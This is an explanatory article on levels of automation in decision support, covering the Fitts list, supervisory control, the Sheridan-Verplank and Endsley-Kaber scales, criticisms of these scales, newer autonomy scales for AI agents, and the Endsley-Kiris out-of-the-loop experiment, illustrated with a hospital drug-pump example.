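# Levels of automation in decision support: how much control a human keeps when a system guides the decision

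## What a decision aid does and what is left to the person

Decision support is any system that supplies information or suggestions while a person makes the decision. Examples include car route planners and hospital software that lists likely diagnoses. Automation is the wider term, which the US Federal Aviation Administration defined in a 2003 design standard as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. A level of automation is a position on a scale that describes which parts of a task the person does and which the machine does. On the scale that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used in 1995, decision support sits just above manual work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined levels of automation mostly in cockpits, air traffic control and process plants. They have kept asking how much the machine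 should do, given that a person has to deal with whatever it gets wrong.

Suppose a patient is recovering from abdominal surgery and their blood pressure starts to fall during the night. With no automation, a nurse measures the pressure by hand, and a doctor works out why it is falling, chooses a treatment and sets up the drip. A bedside monitor can take over the measuring and sound an alarm when the pressure drops below a limit. Software can combine the pressure with the temperature, pulse and blood tests and display the most likely cause, such as an infection in the blood. It can also recommend a dose of a drug that raises the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. All of these tools are decision support, and the doctor still makes the decision.

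The software can also be connected to the infusion pump, the device that pushes the drug into a vein. Under approval, the pump starts only if the doctor agrees. Under veto, it starts after a set delay unless the doctor objects. In a third arrangement, it starts without the doctor's input, and the doctor reads about it in the chart afterwards. Approval is a borderline case of decision support because the doctor makes the final decision, but only about a dose the software has already picked.

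An alarm, an automatic diagnosis, a recommended dose and a pump each take over a different part of a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave these parts the names that most later researchers use: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. A hospital can automate one of these stages heavily and the next not at all. For example, a doctor might choose the treatment without help after a fully automatic diagnosis, or make the diagnosis and have a system choose the drug automatically. Any description of how automated a ward is therefore needs to specify the stage.

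A decision aid can be a person. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984) as a question-answerer and advice-giver, and gave the example of a coach who stands beside an athlete and shouts advice. He also quantified what such an adviser contributes. If a patient's falling blood pressure has sixteen possible causes, all equally likely at first, identifying the cause with certainty provides log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. Software that gives infection a probability of 1/2, and bleeding and heart failure 1/4 each, leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty, so its output provides 2.5 bits.

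This measure depends on how specific an answer is, not on whether it is true. Software that puts all its probability on the wrong cause also scores 4 bits. Sheridan therefore defined a second quantity, calibration, which is the match between the aid's model and some reference such as the truth. One of his formulas for the mismatch is C = Σ q log(q/p), where p is the probability that the aid assigns to each cause and q is the reference probability. If the patient is in fact bleeding, q is 1 for bleeding and 0 for everything else, and C reduces to log₂(1/p). C is then 2 bits for the software that gave bleeding a probability of a quarter, and infinite for the software that put everything on infection. Sheridan thought the infinite value sensible, because no amount of evidence can shift a probability that starts at zero. The doctor can see how specific the advice is, but she has to judge for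 herself how well calibrated it is.

### The Fitts list

Designers did not always think in terms of a range. Their question was which jobs to give to people and which to machines, and the best-known answer came out of a study of air traffic control. Ten psychologists wrote it for the US Air Navigation Development Board, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared the abilities of people with those of the machines of the day:

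| Humans surpassed machines at | Machines surpassed humans at |
|---|---|
| detecting very small amounts of light or sound | responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | deductive reasoning, including computation |
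| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

Some of these entries rested on measurements. For example, after experimenters blindfolded and disoriented them, pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin recovering the aircraft on instruments, far longer than an autopilot would need. Other entries were less firmly based, and the psychologists called judgement a "nebulous ability". They also warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do.

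Later writers called this the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) describe its literal reading as a rule to automate each function that the machine performs better and give the operator the rest. On the ward, the monitor would measure, the computer would calculate and the doctor would judge.

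This rule does not fit the diagnosis software, because the doctor and the software work on the same function. The software ranks causes and the doctor weighs the ranking, but the list only offers a choice between them. The rule also gives no guidance when either could do the job acceptably. On a quiet night the doctor may prefer to work out the dose herself, and with four emergencies at once she may want the software to do it. William Rouse raised this point in 1994, in a passage that de Winter and Dodou cite, when he asked why a task should belong strictly to one performer. The list's entries also go out of date. In 1951 no machine could reason inductively, but by 2011 de Winter and Dodou could point to machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning.

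Other critics objected to the idea of substituting a machine for a person. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued that automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so a list of who does what cannot settle how to divide the work. If software makes the diagnosis, for example, the doctor now has to judge that diagnosis, notice when the software lacks a blood test, and stay able to diagnose on nights when it is down. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had made a similar argument about industrial processes, where automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to the founders of human factors, engineers who compared people with machines and then used training, design and automation to make people perform as reliably as the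 machines.

Parasuraman and his co-authors accepted that automation changes human activity, but still thought designers could choose sensibly which functions to automate and how far. Dekker and Woods wanted to ask instead how to make people and machines get along together. De Winter and Dodou replied to such critics that talk of partnership doesn't tell an engineer explicitly whether to automate a given function, and that such theories are hard to prove wrong. Their objection is fair, but they defend Fitts's list as a theory that explains which functions designers have in fact automated, mostly the routine ones, and not as a guide to engineering decisions. The list could explain those choices and still be useless to someone deciding whether the pump should wait for the doctor's consent. Fitts himself called the attempt "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

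The 1951 study was more nuanced than its list. It described four possible futures for air traffic control: fully automatic control, automatic control with human monitors, semi-automatic machinery with people performing the critical functions, and human control with much better displays and computers. The last is essentially decision support. The psychologists were most doubtful about human monitoring, because people who have little to do for long stretches become bored and inattentive. They proposed as a working principle that machines should monitor people instead, with equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

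### Supervisory control

Computers pushed operators towards monitoring. Sheridan calls the resulting arrangement supervisory control. A person interprets what is happening with a computer's help and sets subgoals, which the computer then works towards automatically. For example, a nurse gives a drug pump's controller a target blood pressure and a maximum dose. The controller reads the pressure every few seconds and adjusts the flow. The nurse doesn't set the flow rate directly, and interacts with the controller much less often than it adjusts the pump.

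The nurse's job through the night is now supervision, which involves very little of the physical work that the pump has replaced. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan divided supervision into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The nurse decides with the doctor what pressure to aim for, enters the target, and watches. If the pressure will not settle, she has to find out whether the fault is in the patient, the sensor or the pump, and perhaps take over by hand. Next time she may choose a different limit.

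A decision aid gives advice to a person, while a supervised controller takes orders from one. Sheridan compared the aid to an organisation's research staff and the controller to its production staff. The aids in use in 1984 advised on matters such as medical diagnosis and mineral prospecting, where nobody had to answer within seconds, and he did not count them as supervisory control. Engineers were by then planning to use aids in the control of nuclear power plants and gas-well blowouts, where the same person would have to take advice and give orders under time pressure, with lives and money at risk. The ward with both diagnosis software and an automatic pump combines the two roles on a smaller scale.

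### Awareness, workload and automation bias

A nurse supervising an automated drug pump cannot do it well if she loses track of the patient. Keeping track is usually called situation awareness, which Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Suppose the patient's blood pressure is steady, which on its own would suggest that all is well, but the pump has raised the dose twice in an hour. A nurse who has noticed both facts has reached the first level. She reaches the second if she realises that the pressure is steady only because the dose keeps rising, so the underlying problem must be getting worse. She reaches the third if she sees that the pump will reach its maximum dose in about twenty minutes and that the pressure will then drop.

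Researchers often measure situation awareness with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blank the displays, and ask questions aimed at each level of awareness, such as what the patient's blood pressure is now, what is holding it up, and what it will do in the next ten minutes. They score the answers against the simulator's record and then resume the simulation. Because participants answer on the spot, the method does not rely on their opinion of their own awareness or on what they recall after the session. It does favour information they hold in memory, so a nurse who knows exactly which screen to consult may score worse than she would perform. Other researchers infer poor awareness from behaviour, such as failing to look at a relevant display, so two experiments that both report a loss of awareness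 may have measured different things.

The 1951 psychologists recognized that a controller cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. The FAA states in its standard that "User awareness of system state cannot be sustained passively", and it requires designers to give users active, meaningful tasks at every level of automation. Without such tasks, users run into the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty of noticing a failure and taking over after a machine has been doing the task.

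Giving people more to do increases their workload, the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire or a second task. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the US space agency, people rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare these factors in pairs and choose which mattered more, and the researcher uses those choices to weight the average. In the second method, people do another task at the same time, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slower responses mean that the main task leaves less capacity for the second. The two measures can disagree, because someone can feel calm and still have no attention to spare.

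The FAA standard advises against both very high and very low workload. It describes how poor automation causes both by adding work for pilots during take-off and landing, when they are already busy, and removing work during the cruise, when they have little to do. Diagnosis software that requires six more data entries in the middle of an emergency would likewise add work when a nurse is already busy.

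People who are short of time or attention may also follow a system's output instead of checking for themselves, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two types. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if a drug keeps an internally bleeding patient's blood pressure just above the alarm limit, no alarm sounds, and the nurse may overlook the pale skin and swelling abdomen. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice, as when the software displays "infection" and the doctor treats an infection although the blood count on the same chart points to bleeding.

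In both cases, the evidence that would have corrected the mistake was available to the doctor. Without it she would only have been misinformed, so an experimenter who wants to show automation bias has to make sure that participants could have found out the truth. The names of these errors can also mislead. When the system acts unless the doctor vetoes it, a doctor who does nothing and lets a wrong dose run has made a commission error, because she has followed wrong advice.

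## The scales that divide control between person and machine

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a ten-level scale of automation, on which approval and veto are adjacent levels. Sheridan and Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the scale for undersea machines with cameras and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. The operator often had to see through murky water and wait for commands to take effect, so it made sense to hand short parts of the job to a computer. In one system that Sheridan's laboratory was building at the time, the operator placed the gripper on a nut, recorded the position and started a program. The arm gave the nut half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set level, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm repeated the cycle. Once the nut came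 free, control returned to the operator, who could also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

The arm did a small job by itself, but only one that the operator had defined. Sheridan and Verplank listed the arrangements on either side of that one. Most later researchers know their list from a shorter version that Parasuraman and colleagues printed in 2000, and the two differ:

| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
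|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the job over for the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person can ignore | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | The computer suggests one option |
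| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The same |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person early enough to stop it | The person has a limited time to veto |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The same |
| 8 | It reports only if the person asks | The same |
| 9 | It reports only if it decides that the person should know | The same |
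| 10 | It also decides whether to do the job at all | It decides everything and ignores the person |

The 1978 list starts with a person who plans everything and lets the machine carry it out, because the robot arm did the physical work at every level, while the 2000 list starts with a person doing the work by hand.

In both versions, one number combines several things. Up to level 4 the computer's advice gets narrower, while the person still decides whether anything happens. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 the computer acts whether or not the person agrees, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told. A doctor has as little power to stop a dose at level 9 as at level 7, but at level 9 she may never learn that the patient received it.

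### Endsley's five levels

Endsley wrote a shorter scale in 1987 for expert systems in cockpits, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists. She took five things that a pilot or a system might do (suggest, concur, veto, decide and act) and distributed them:

| Level | Person | System |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | decides, acts | |
| 2. Decision support | decides, acts | suggests |
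| 3. Consensual AI | concurs | decides, acts |
| 4. Monitored AI | vetoes | decides, acts |
| 5. Full automation | | decides, acts |

Endsley and Kiris used these levels in their 1995 experiment. The scale is easy to apply because each row differs from the next in who holds which role. But deciding and acting both pass to the system between levels 2 and 3, so the scale has no row for a person who makes the choice and a machine that carries it out, as when a nurse types a flow rate into an ordinary drug pump.

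### Ten combinations of four functions

Endsley's next scale, written with the industrial engineer David Kaber, has several such rows. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) presented it to process engineers, but later researchers usually cite *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999). The scale splits a job into four functions. Monitoring is scanning displays to see what state the system is in, generating is formulating options or strategies, selecting is deciding on one of them, and implementing is carrying it out.

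The person, the computer or both together can perform each function, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. Endsley and Kaber chose ten. They had in mind air traffic control, flying, advanced manufacturing and the remote operation of machines, where people pursue several goals at once and have too little time for all of them. In the table, P stands for the person and C for the computer:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
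|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | P | P | P | P |
| 2. Action support | P and C | P | P | P and C |
| 3. Batch processing | P and C | P | P | C |
| 4. Shared control | P and C | P and C | P | P and C |
| 5. Decision support | P and C | P and C | P | C |
| 6. Blended decision making | P and C | P and C | P and C | C |
| 7. Rigid system | P and C | C | P | C |
| 8. Automated decision making | P and C | P and C | C | C |
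| 9. Supervisory control | P and C | C | C | C |
| 10. Full automation | C | C | C | C |

Decision support was level 2 of 5 in the 1987 scale and is level 5 of 10 in the later one, where its definition has also changed. In the 1987 scale the person decided and acted, whereas in the 10-level scale the person selects an option and the computer carries it out. On a hospital ward, decision support under the 1987 definition would show a recommended dose on a screen, and the doctor would set up the drip by hand. Under the later definition, the doctor would tap one of the doses on the screen and the pump would deliver it.

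None of the ten rows exactly fits the first kind, because whenever the computer helps to generate options, it also does some of the implementing. The nearest row is shared control. Anyone who reads that people did well or badly "with decision support" therefore has to check who carried out the decision. This can matter a good deal. In Kaber and Endsley's own experiment, students completed the most tasks at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped to carry out actions and the students chose the strategy.

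### A level for each stage

Parasuraman and colleagues gave each of their four stages its own level. In their model, the ten-level list applies to the third stage, selecting an action. They described the levels of the other stages more loosely, as a range from low to high. On the ward the ranges might look like this:

| Stage | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The monitor shows every reading and highlights the abnormal ones | The monitor hides readings that it classes as unimportant |
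| Analysing it | A trend line extends the blood pressure into the next hour | Software combines pressure, pulse, temperature and blood tests into one diagnosis |
| Selecting an action | Software lists all the usual treatments | Software chooses a treatment without asking |
| Implementing it | The doctor sets up the drip with a little mechanical help | The pump delivers the dose |

A system then has a profile of four levels instead of a single number. The profile takes more work to write down, but a single number leaves out a lot. For example, diagnosis software that leaves the treatment entirely to the doctor does not properly fit on the 1978 list, because every step on that list concerns a choice of action.

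The table below places five arrangements from the ward on all four scales. For the stage model, it shows only the last two stages because monitoring and diagnosis are the same in all five arrangements.

| On the ward | 1978 (ten levels) | 1987 (five levels) | 1999 (ten levels) | 2000 (stages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommends a dose, and the doctor decides and sets up the drip by hand | 4 | 2, decision support | 4, shared control (nearest) | selecting 4, implementing low |
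| Software lists three doses, the doctor picks one and the pump delivers it | 2 | no matching level | 5, decision support | selecting 3, implementing high |
| Software picks a dose, and the pump starts if the doctor agrees | 5 | 3, consensual AI | 6, blended decision making | selecting 5, implementing high |
| The pump starts after a delay unless the doctor objects | 6 | 4, monitored AI | 9, supervisory control | selecting 6, implementing high |
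| The pump starts, and the doctor gets a message afterwards | 7 | 5, full automation | 9, supervisory control | selecting 7, implementing high |

The last two rows have the same level on the 1999 scale because none of its four functions covers asking for permission or reporting back. Someone studying vetoes needs the 1978 or 1987 scale, or the stage model, which adopted the 1978 list. Someone studying what happens when a person stops doing the physical work needs the 1999 scale or the stage model.

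### Degree of automation

Researchers who want to compare experiments that automated different stages have to decide which system counts as more automated. Wickens and others do this with a rank that they call the degree of automation. The rank depends on three assumptions:

- A higher level within a stage is more automation. A pump that starts unless the doctor objects ranks above a pump that waits for her consent.
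- A later stage is more automation. Software that picks the treatment ranks above software that picks the diagnosis, if both work at the same level.
- Higher levels at more stages add up. A system that diagnoses, chooses the drug and delivers it ranks above one that only suggests a diagnosis.

The first two apply only when everything else is equal. The ranks show which of two systems has more automation, but not how much more. The step from rank 1 to rank 2 may be small in one experiment and large in another.

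Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked by how much they automate. One hospital might buy software that works out a single diagnosis automatically and leaves the treatment to the doctor, while another buys software that leaves the diagnosis to the doctor and then lists six possible treatments. The first system automates an early stage at a high level and the second automates a later stage at a low level, so the first ranks higher by level and the second by stage. Ranking them overall would require measuring how many levels a stage is worth, which nobody has done. A meta-analysis that ranked the conditions of 18 experiments by level and stage avoided this problem because none of the experiments contained such a pair.

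Endsley and Kaber's ladder places level 7, the rigid system, above level 6, blended decision making, but the three assumptions don't support ranking either level above the other. At level 6, the person and the computer both generate options and share the selection. At level 7, the computer generates all the options and the person selects one. For example, a doctor at level 6 sees a dose that the software has picked and can accept it or choose another, while at level 7 she must choose a dose herself from a fixed menu.

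The second assumption is also open to doubt. An ordinary pump that holds the rate a nurse has typed in automates the last stage completely. Under the rule, it ranks above fully automatic diagnosis, though few doctors would say that the pump takes more control away from them. The assumption seems more reasonable in practice, because systems that automate a late stage have usually automated the earlier ones too.

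### Arguments against a single line

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who design robots to work alongside people, would start with how people and machines rely on each other during a job rather than how control is divided between them. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, puts this interdependence at the centre of design. In the method that grew out of this idea, a designer breaks the job into small steps and asks who could do each one, who could help, and what they would need from each other. Each party should be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it.

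On the ward, the software can track blood pressure every second but can't detect that the patient's skin has gone pale. The nurse can see the skin but can't watch the pressure all night. Assigning "diagnosis" to one or both of them doesn't help them work together. Analyzing what each needs from the other might lead to a field where the nurse can enter what she sees and a display of which blood tests the software has used. De Winter and Dodou's complaint that talk of partnership gives engineers nothing definite to do has less force here, since the analysis produces a list of things to build. But the list applies to one job on one ward and doesn't provide general predictions about how people will perform, which the scales were meant to help researchers find.

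Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, calls the ten levels "mind-limiting" in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) because a designer who thinks in them must give up some human control for every gain in automation. He replaces the single line with two axes, one for automation and one for control. Airbags and pacemakers are high on automation and low on control, since nobody has time to intervene. Piano playing is low on automation and high on control because people do it for the pleasure of mastering it. Mousetraps and land mines are low on both. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to aim high on both, as with surgical robots that let a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs.

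The surgical robot is a good argument against rating a whole job with one number. It is a weaker argument against the stage model, which can easily describe a surgeon choosing the cut and a machine doing much of the cutting. Shneiderman accepts that the stages refine the levels but thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal. That reading is hard to reconcile with the model's purpose, which is to help designers decide how far to automate each function. His own chart also lacks a rule for measuring control, so two designers could put the same pump in different corners of it.

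He is more persuasive on interlocks, devices that prevent a person from doing something dangerous. A pilot can engage reverse thrust on a jet only when a sensor in the landing gear detects that the aircraft is on the ground. A drug pump can likewise block any dose above a maximum. In these cases the person decides and the machine can block the action. None of the four scales has a level for this, although it is close to the 1951 psychologists' recommendation that machines monitor people.

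Kaber criticised the scales nearly two decades after he and Endsley published theirs, in a 2018 article that opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he collected complaints that designers should never use some of the levels, that the levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they don't address the right design question. He also conceded that experiments on levels of automation had produced conflicting results. He proposed making the models more detailed. In the meantime, he wanted to keep them because they are handy and designers have nothing better.

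Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic nuclear plant simulators, thought this far too lenient. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone other than students, and that those four show little of the predicted pattern. They suspect that the concept of levels is itself faulty, in which case finer levels will not help.

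They also report what happened when practitioners tried to use levels. Several airlines wrote policies that arranged cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other aids in many combinations, which have no single order from less to more automated. The airlines dropped the fixed levels and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. In 2014 a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger described both ten-level scales to a workshop of drilling engineers and asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody did.

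Endsley defended the concept in the same special issue, in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. Her earlier work with Kaber explains its practical value. Engineers who look only at what a computer can do tend to automate everything possible and leave the operator with whatever remains, usually monitoring. Thinking in levels makes them consider intermediate arrangements that keep the operator involved. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the degree-of-automation model and elaborating it could both meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. A designer could, for example, skip the fine ranking and ask only whether a system chooses an action as well as analysing information.

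Endsley's practical argument holds up against most of the criticism, because engineers have to divide the work somehow and a list of intermediate arrangements gives them more options. The airlines' experience is a problem for any single scale, even one used only for description. Separate levels for each stage or device would describe a cockpit better, but Jamieson and Skraaning warn that this approach leads to a separate description for every situation and leaves designers with no general rule. Experiments are needed to test whether levels predict how people perform, and the doubts about their use of student participants and simple tasks are serious.

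### The ladder in scales for AI agents

People have kept writing scales despite the arguments. *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* traces them back to the end of the 1950s, and AI agents have prompted new ones. These agents are programs, now usually built on language models, that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directly applies the ten-level list from 2000 to classify systems that help analysts explore data. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) instead adapts the 0-to-5 scale used for self-driving cars. Level 1 of Mirsky's scale includes a grammar checker that waits for the writer to accept each correction, and level 3 includes a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself and calls the surgeon if there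 is unexpected bleeding.

Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, defined five levels by whether an agent has the authority to carry out a task, split it into smaller ones, start new ones, and change how the team works together. They placed these levels on the old list, with a passive tool at level 1, an assistant that makes suggestions at levels 2 to 4, an agent that executes assigned tasks at 5 and 6, one that also starts its own subtasks at 6 and 7, and one that reorganises the collaboration at 8 to 10.

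The match is loose at the highest levels. Levels 8 to 10 of the 1978 list mostly concern what the computer reports to the person, but an agent could bring in other agents and rearrange the workflow while reporting every step. The list has no level for that power because it describes how a person and a computer handle one job that has already been set.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, made the most influential break with the old wording by naming each level after the user's role:

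| Level | The user is | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | The user plans and directs the work. The agent helps on request and needs approval for anything it proposes itself |
| 2 | a collaborator | Both plan and work. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | a consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks for advice and preferences. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
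| 4 | an approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches an action that the user must sign off |
| 5 | an observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues follow a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy through all five levels. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user reads and takes the lead. At level 4 it finds the sources, chooses the data and runs the analysis, stopping to ask for a password and to confirm the format of the report. The underlying model and its tools stay the same. Feng and colleagues want to show that autonomy, which they define as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, is a choice for developers and doesn't follow automatically from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before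 every action, while one that can use only a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised.

At level 1 of this scheme, the user approves each action the agent proposes. At level 4 she approves only a few kinds of action, some of which she has listed in advance, and between two approvals the agent may have made hundreds of choices that nobody looked at. The older scales deal with one decision at a time, so they would put both arrangements at the same level. The scheme has no separate level for veto. Users at levels 2 and 3 can interrupt the agent, but none of the five roles includes a waiting period after which the agent acts unless the user objects.

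Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and they sketch a test for it. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it approvals, then advice, and so on down the levels until it passes. The agent's level is set by the least help it needs to pass. This test fits poorly with their own definition, which treats the level as the developers' choice. An agent that is bad at the tasks would need a lot of help and get a low level, just like a capable agent whose developers had made it stop and ask. The test would have to distinguish these two cases before a certificate could show what the developers had chosen.

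The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces its origins to Sheridan and Verplank but adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which are named after the person's role, and applies stricter controls at higher levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares these levels with a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which names each level after the AI's role. Both scales include a "consultant", but at level 2 of the Morris scale this is an AI that waits for a person to call on it, while at level 3 of the Feng scale it is the person, whom the agent consults.

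## Endsley and Kiris: decision support as low automation, and what happens when the system fails

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested all five levels of Endsley's cockpit scale, from manual work to full automation. People chose routes for a car journey with help from a simulated expert system, which then failed. If the level of automation predicts performance, people who had made their own choices with decision support should have coped better with the failure than people who had watched the system choose.

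Endsley and Kiris came to this question from work on fighter aircraft. An expert system that combines readings from several sensors usually produces probabilities, such as a 75% chance that one option is right. In *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (1993), they described two ways to handle these probabilities. The system can show them and let the pilot weigh them, or it can resolve the uncertainty by its own rules and save the pilot the effort. They warned that with the second approach, the pilot may lose information he needs for a decision later in the flight.

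### The car-navigation experiment

The 1993 study also used a car-navigation task, and one of its scenarios gives a good idea of the decisions involved. A driver on the outskirts of a town is running late and can afford only four gallons of petrol. The expert system estimates the petrol and time for three roads and attaches a probability to each:

| Road | Petrol | Time | System's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
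| Freeway | 4.2 gallons | 2 h 10 min | 25% |
| Two-lane highway | 3.2 gallons | 2 h 30 min | 63% |
| One-lane main road | 3.0 gallons | 3 h 5 min | 12% |

In one example, the freeway is the fastest road but uses more petrol than the driver can afford, so the highway is the best choice. In a 1993 study, Endsley and Kiris used a system that only gave advice, and varied how it displayed its confidence to 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students. Both groups decided fastest when the system labelled its confidence in each option as high, medium or low.

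In 1995, Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of automation that differed in how much of the decision the system made. At the manual level, the driver decided without the system. At the next level, the system recommended an option. At the third, it made a choice that needed the driver's consent, and at the fourth, it made a choice that the driver could veto. The fifth level was full automation. When the system failed, participants at every level had to decide by themselves.

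Endsley and Kiris timed these decisions and tested the participants' situation awareness. They also recorded workload and confidence, but based their argument on the time and awareness results. After the failure, people who had been working with the automation decided more slowly than those who had worked manually throughout, and the slowest decisions were associated with low situation awareness. Both the slowdown and the loss of awareness were greater under full automation than at the intermediate levels.

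People who had worked with the system scored lower only on understanding, the second of Endsley's three levels of awareness, and they did so under partial as well as full automation. They still knew the basic facts, which make up the first level. In the example, such a driver could report that the freeway takes 4.2 gallons without having registered that this rules out that route.

People who made every choice themselves but had a system's advice understood the situation less well than people who worked everything out alone, though better than people whose system did everything. The clearest difference was between full automation and the levels below it. The results give much less reason to rank decision support above the neighbouring levels, approval and veto.

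### Control loops and information loops

Engineers say a person is "in the loop" when they are part of a cycle of action and feedback, like a driver who turns the wheel, sees the car move and corrects. *Humanwashing* (2026) separates this control loop from an information loop, which keeps a person aware of what is happening, and reads the 1995 article as mainly about the second. The distinction matters for decision support because a system that only advises never takes the user out of the control loop. A doctor who reads a recommended dose and orders it has full control, but she can still be partly out of the information loop if she has stopped working out why the dose is right.

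Research on self-driving cars defines the loop differently. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) uses a scheme by Merat and colleagues, in which a driver who steers and monitors is in the control loop, a driver who only monitors is on it, and a driver who does neither is out of it. The 1995 results suggest that an attentive driver on the loop could see every car around her and still understand how the traffic is developing less well than if she were driving.

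*Humanwashing* also argues that decision systems have no real equivalent of the feedback loop in a remotely operated machine. A robot operator sees the effect of each command, but a bank's lending software draws on records from many places, and nobody expects the outcome of a loan to be reported back to all of them. On this view, a person who approves the software's decisions may be "in the loop" only in name. The objection is strongest when results arrive late or go to someone else. It is weaker on a hospital ward, where the doctor can see within minutes whether a drug has raised the patient's blood pressure.

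### Why people lose track

Endsley and Kiris attributed the out-of-the-loop problem to the loss of the skill to do the job by hand and the loss of situation awareness. They gave three sources for the loss of situation awareness: poor vigilance and complacency, changes in the feedback that people receive, and a shift from active to passive processing. Endsley later listed the same three sources in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*.

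**Vigilance** is the ability to keep attending to something that rarely changes. It declines during long monitoring, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The person's mind may also wander, and Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) reviewed the links between automated work and mind wandering in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. Tiredness and mind wandering could lead to the same failure, and *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* uses eye movements to distinguish disengagement from falling vigilance.

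Kaber and Endsley describe complacency as trust that the computer will perform flawlessly, which develops most easily when the automation is very reliable. They give the example of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987 and killed all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. A warning system should have alerted them, but it failed, and they had not checked the settings themselves.

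*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) showed how the reliability of an automatic system affects whether people notice its failures. Participants steered a tracking display and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Participants who had only the gauges to watch detected nearly all the faults, so the failures happened because people with several tasks put their attention where they thought they needed it, and not simply because they trusted the system too much.

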